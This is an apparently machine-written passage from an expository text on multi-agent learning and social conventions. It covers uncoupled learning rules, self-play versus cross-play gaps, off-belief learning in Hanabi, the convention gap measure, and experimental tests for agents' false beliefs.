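A group can also lose a good outcome when one member stops adjusting to the others, even if that member never changes its action. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study learners that see only their own payoffs. All but one follow a rule much like Pradelski and Young's but with only two moods, so a content player whose payoff changes usually becomes discontent at once. If every player followed this rule in an interdependent game, the group would spend nearly all its time at the outcome with the highest total payoff.

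In one of the paper's examples, three players each choose A or B. These are the payoffs when player 3 chooses B:

| Players 1 and 2 choose | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Player 3 earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B, A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B, B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If all three players follow the rule, player 1 settles on A and the others on B, for a total of 1.0. If player 3 instead always chooses B, player 1 settles on B and the total falls to 0.2, even though player 3 also chooses B in the best outcome.

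Player 1 earns 0.1 more from B when player 3 is on B, and can't see that this lowers player 2's payoff. Player 2's discontent can affect player 1 indirectly if player 3 follows the rule, but not if player 3 is stubborn. When player 3 follows the rule, player 2 starts choosing at random, which changes player 3's payoff. Player 3 then starts choosing at random too, which changes player 1's payoff.

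No other completely uncoupled rule avoids the problem in every interdependent game. To prove this, Shah and Marden change the example so that when the players choose A, B, B, players 1 and 2 get 0 and player 3 gets 0.1. Player 1 should now choose B. But with player 3 stuck on B, player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both versions. Any rule that uses only player 1's own actions and payoffs must lead to the same choice in both, so it fails in one of them.

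A player who chooses at random does a different kind of damage by keeping others who follow this rule from ever settling. A selfish player can also exploit any completely uncoupled rule that reliably maximises the total payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, one player can run the shared rule on false payoffs, entering 0.9 when it earns 0.8 and 0.02 when it earns 0.5. The pair then settles on the outcome where that player earns 0.8 and the other earns nothing.

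These learners have no beliefs about one another, so the one making the false assumption is a designer who expects everyone to follow the rule. But a player with beliefs could make a similar mistake. After seeing player 3 choose B a thousand times, that player could predict the next choice correctly and still be wrong about whether player 3 would respond to a change.

Some conventions still work when one agent deviates. If Cara's button sticks on R while Ann and Ben pick L in the majority game, only Cara loses. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) gives an intermediate case, in which five agents each earn 1 for every other agent whose action matches theirs. If one always chooses A, the other four can settle on B and earn 3 each, though all five could have earned 4 each by choosing A.

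### When a partner is replaced

Agents that learn together may adopt a convention that strangers don't share. Researchers look for this by comparing an agent's self-play score, which it earns with the partner it trained with, and its cross-play score, which it earns with partners from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the standard calculation. If *J*(*i*, *j*) is the average score when an agent from run *i* plays with one from run *j*, and there are *S* runs, the gap is

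(1/*S*) Σ *J*(*i*, *i*) − (1/(*S*(*S* − 1))) Σ *J*(*i*, *j*), where the second sum covers all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*.

Suppose ten pairs learn the dinner game separately and five settle on each restaurant. Their self-play score is 1. For any given player, four of the nine other pairs go to the same restaurant, so the cross-play score is 4/9 and the gap is 5/9.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes cross-play as an easy way to judge whether a training method might produce agents that can coordinate with people. But cross-play usually pairs agents from separate runs of the same code, while real strangers would write their own. Wolski and colleagues varied the code for one training method in a cooperative game called Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners trained on the same code and 4.85 with partners trained on different code, so cross-play using the same code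 worked well as a test there.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses Cat & Dog, the game in which Alice must let Bob know which animal she sees, to show how self-play fails. Agents trained in self-play learned to signal with the light. With partners from other training runs, they earned 10 about half the time and lost 10 otherwise.

Off-belief learning avoids such arbitrary signals by changing how agents interpret the past. An agent assumes that all earlier actions came from a fixed policy, π₀, and that everyone will follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. It values an action *a* at

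*Q*(*a*) = Σ *P*₀(*s*) *V*₁(*s*, *a*).

Here *P*₀(*s*) is the probability of situation *s* if past actions came from π₀, and *V*₁(*s*, *a*) is the expected score from taking *a* in *s* if everyone then follows π₁.

At level 1, π₀ chooses at random, so Bob learns nothing from the light and would decline to guess. Alice therefore removes the wall. They earn 5, as they would with any partner trained this way. These agents coordinate with strangers because they are deliberately trained to share a false belief, that their partner has acted at random so far.

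At level 2, agents interpret past actions as if level-1 agents had taken them, and each higher level likewise assumes the level below it. Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players use a limited supply of hints, each naming a colour or number, to help each other play cards in the right order. The maximum score is 25. One comparison method, Other-Play, stops agents from basing conventions on differences between interchangeable things, such as card colours.

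| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, a self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents came from earlier work with different networks, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Other-Play agents did well in cross-play but much worse with the agent that imitated human players. A good cross-play score therefore shows only that agents trained by the same method are compatible.

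Off-belief learning doesn't solve the majority game. Hu and colleagues note that when players choose once and at the same time, off-belief learning is identical to self-play and can reach either equilibrium. They suggest treating the players as if they moved in turn, without seeing each other's moves. In the dinner game, the second player would then assume that the first chose at random, and would have no reason to prefer either restaurant.

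People can also be wrong about how well they will coordinate with new partners. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (Weber and Camerer, 2003), pairs played as small firms. A "manager" described pictures so that an "employee" could pick out the right ones, and each pair developed its own shorthand. The experimenters then merged two firms, so one manager had to direct both employees. Performance fell, and participants who were paid to predict it had been too optimistic. They also blamed the people from the other firm instead of the clash between the two shorthands. Each group had underestimated how much its success depended on its own convention.

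A new partner may be able to follow a better convention than the one it currently uses, but an agent that adopts the partner's convention at once may never find out. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trained agents with some partners that followed a single convention and others that could adapt to a few. The agents learned to try a more valuable convention before accepting their partner's. When conventions differed in value, the agents did 10 to 50% better with adaptable partners than earlier methods did, and up to 5% worse with inflexible ones. In a repeated matching game, these agents tested an inflexible partner for three to six rounds before giving in, while most other agents gave in within three.

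### Measuring what hints convey

A lower score after a swap shows that a convention existed but not what it was, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) points out. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) instead uses a measure based on individual plays in Hanabi. Suppose the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and only three are safe to play. The literal probability of failure is then 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities over many plays, minus the share of plays that actually failed.

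Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. The gap was 26.2 percentage points for human pairs on a site whose community teaches conventions, and −0.6 for simulated pairs of rule-based programs.

Results for people playing with AI partners suggest how much damage a misreading might do. People took similar literal risks with three different programs, 38 to 41% on average. They failed on 34.4% of plays with a program that didn't consider how people would interpret its hints, but on only 14.4% with the best of the other two. Perhaps people read a meaning into the first program's hints that wasn't there. The gap between literal risk and failure rate can't confirm this, because it doesn't measure what the player inferred. A partner who simply hints at playable cards also produces a positive gap,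 whether or not the players share a convention.

Breaking the gap down by situation can show where a convention operates. After a colour hint about one card, experienced players sometimes play a different card that they have had no hint about. Fukushima and Puphal calculate a literal failure rate of 69.6% for these plays, but only 5.7% of them failed. Players on the site learn this convention from one another, and off-belief agents almost never make such plays.

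### Four ways to expose a false belief

Experimenters can test beliefs more directly by asking for predictions, revealing actions, swapping a partner or making a player try something new. Ann's mistake about Cara in the original majority game shows how each test works.

If Ann gives an event probability *p*, we can score her (1 − *p*)² when it happens and *p*² when it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and she does best on average by reporting what she believes. Ann puts the chance of Cara picking R at 50%, so she scores 0.25 in every round, while a player who knows that Cara always picks L scores 0. The experimenter should hide the scores from Ann until the end, because they would reveal Cara's choices.

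A prediction of 50% could mean that Ann is unsure or that she firmly believes Cara tosses a coin. To find out which, the experimenter can ask how likely Cara is to pick R at least once in the next ten rounds. If Ann believes Cara tosses a coin, she should say 99.9%. If she thinks Cara has settled on one letter but doesn't know which, she should say 50%.

Revealing everyone's actions would correct Ann's error, but her behaviour wouldn't show that she had been wrong, because learning that both partners pick L would give her even more reason to keep picking L. To detect the error, the experimenter would need to ask for her prediction before revealing the actions. The same test would make the hare hunter change her action, so damaging errors are easier to detect by watching behaviour.

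Replacing Ben with someone who always picks R wouldn't change Ann's payoff, because she would still match Cara. But suppose the experimenter announces the replacement and offers a bonus of 0.1 for picking L. If Ann knew what Cara does, she would expect 1.1 from L and 1 from R. With her false belief, she expects 0.6 from L and 1 from R, so she switches to R, which reveals her mistake.

The experimenter could also make Ann pick R while the others stay on L. She would earn 0, but a single 0 would be weak evidence against her belief, because she expected it with a probability of one half. She would give five in a row a probability of only 1 in 32. Ann would earn 5 less over the five trials, while Ben and Cara would lose nothing because they would still match. The trials wouldn't expose a belief that L earns 1 whatever anyone else does. Only a round with both partners on R could disprove that.

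Forcing players to change also disturbs play in ways unrelated to their beliefs. Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 off-belief agents from making the type of play that contributed most to their convention gap, and their score fell by 0.39. Blocking equally frequent plays at random lowered it by 0.27, so most of the loss was general disruption. The losses from blocking eight types one at a time added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. The agents had apparently replaced each blocked signal with another. A test that removes one signal can therefore make a convention seem less important than it is.

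The table shows which of the five kinds of error each test can catch in general:

| Error about | Scored predictions | Revealed actions | Swapped partner | Forced new action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the others do | Yes | Yes | If the swap changes payoffs or choices | If the payoff depends on it |
| What determines one's payoff | If someone tests the prediction | If the actions vary enough | If the payoff depends on that partner | For the action tried |
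| What would follow a deviation | If someone then deviates | No | Only if the newcomer deviates | Yes |
| Why the others conform | Only if we can learn their reasons | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Whether an alternative exists | Yes, by asking | Only if someone uses one | If the newcomer brings one | If the others can follow |

Errors about motives are the hardest to catch. Matza's private interviews revealed the gang members' doubts, and the end of the French threat revealed what Britain and the colonies thought of their arrangement. Simple reward learners make no predictions about other players, so researchers can only compare the values these learners store with each action's actual payoffs.

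### What the remedies cost

If the hare hunter explored more, it would soon join the hunt. But exploration also lowers average payoffs. When three learners in the majority game each choose at random in 10% of rounds, they earn about 0.95 on average instead of 1. An exploring player can also look to the others like Shah and Marden's random deviant, and Shah and Marden's rule works only because experiments are rare. When several players explore at the same time, this can mislead them, as it misled the shopkeepers.

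Shared observation can work with very little data. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained simulated drivers in separate groups, and some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. When training also rewarded agents for imitating a few observed actions from the group they were going to join, they were much more likely to learn that group's side. This depends on the group already having a stable convention. Observation can also reinforce errors about motives, as it did in the gangs, and it helps sellers match one another's prices.

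Shah and Marden suggest that communication or coordination might make learning more robust to deviants, but they don't test this. People don't always benefit from more information. In Colman's experiments, telling pairs that they were linked didn't help them. Weber and Camerer's merged firms could talk, but the words they used were among the things they had failed to coordinate.

Whether a harmless error is worth correcting depends on what might change. If Ann's group is certain to switch to the rule that requires all three to match, she will lose 0.2 a round because of her error. The five forced trials mean a loss of 5, which Ann's gains alone would outweigh only if the group plays more than 25 rounds under the new rule. If all three sat out, Ben and Cara would also lose 0.2 a round, so the group's gains from the trials would outweigh the loss after nine rounds. Asking Ann what she expects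 Cara to do would sacrifice much less.
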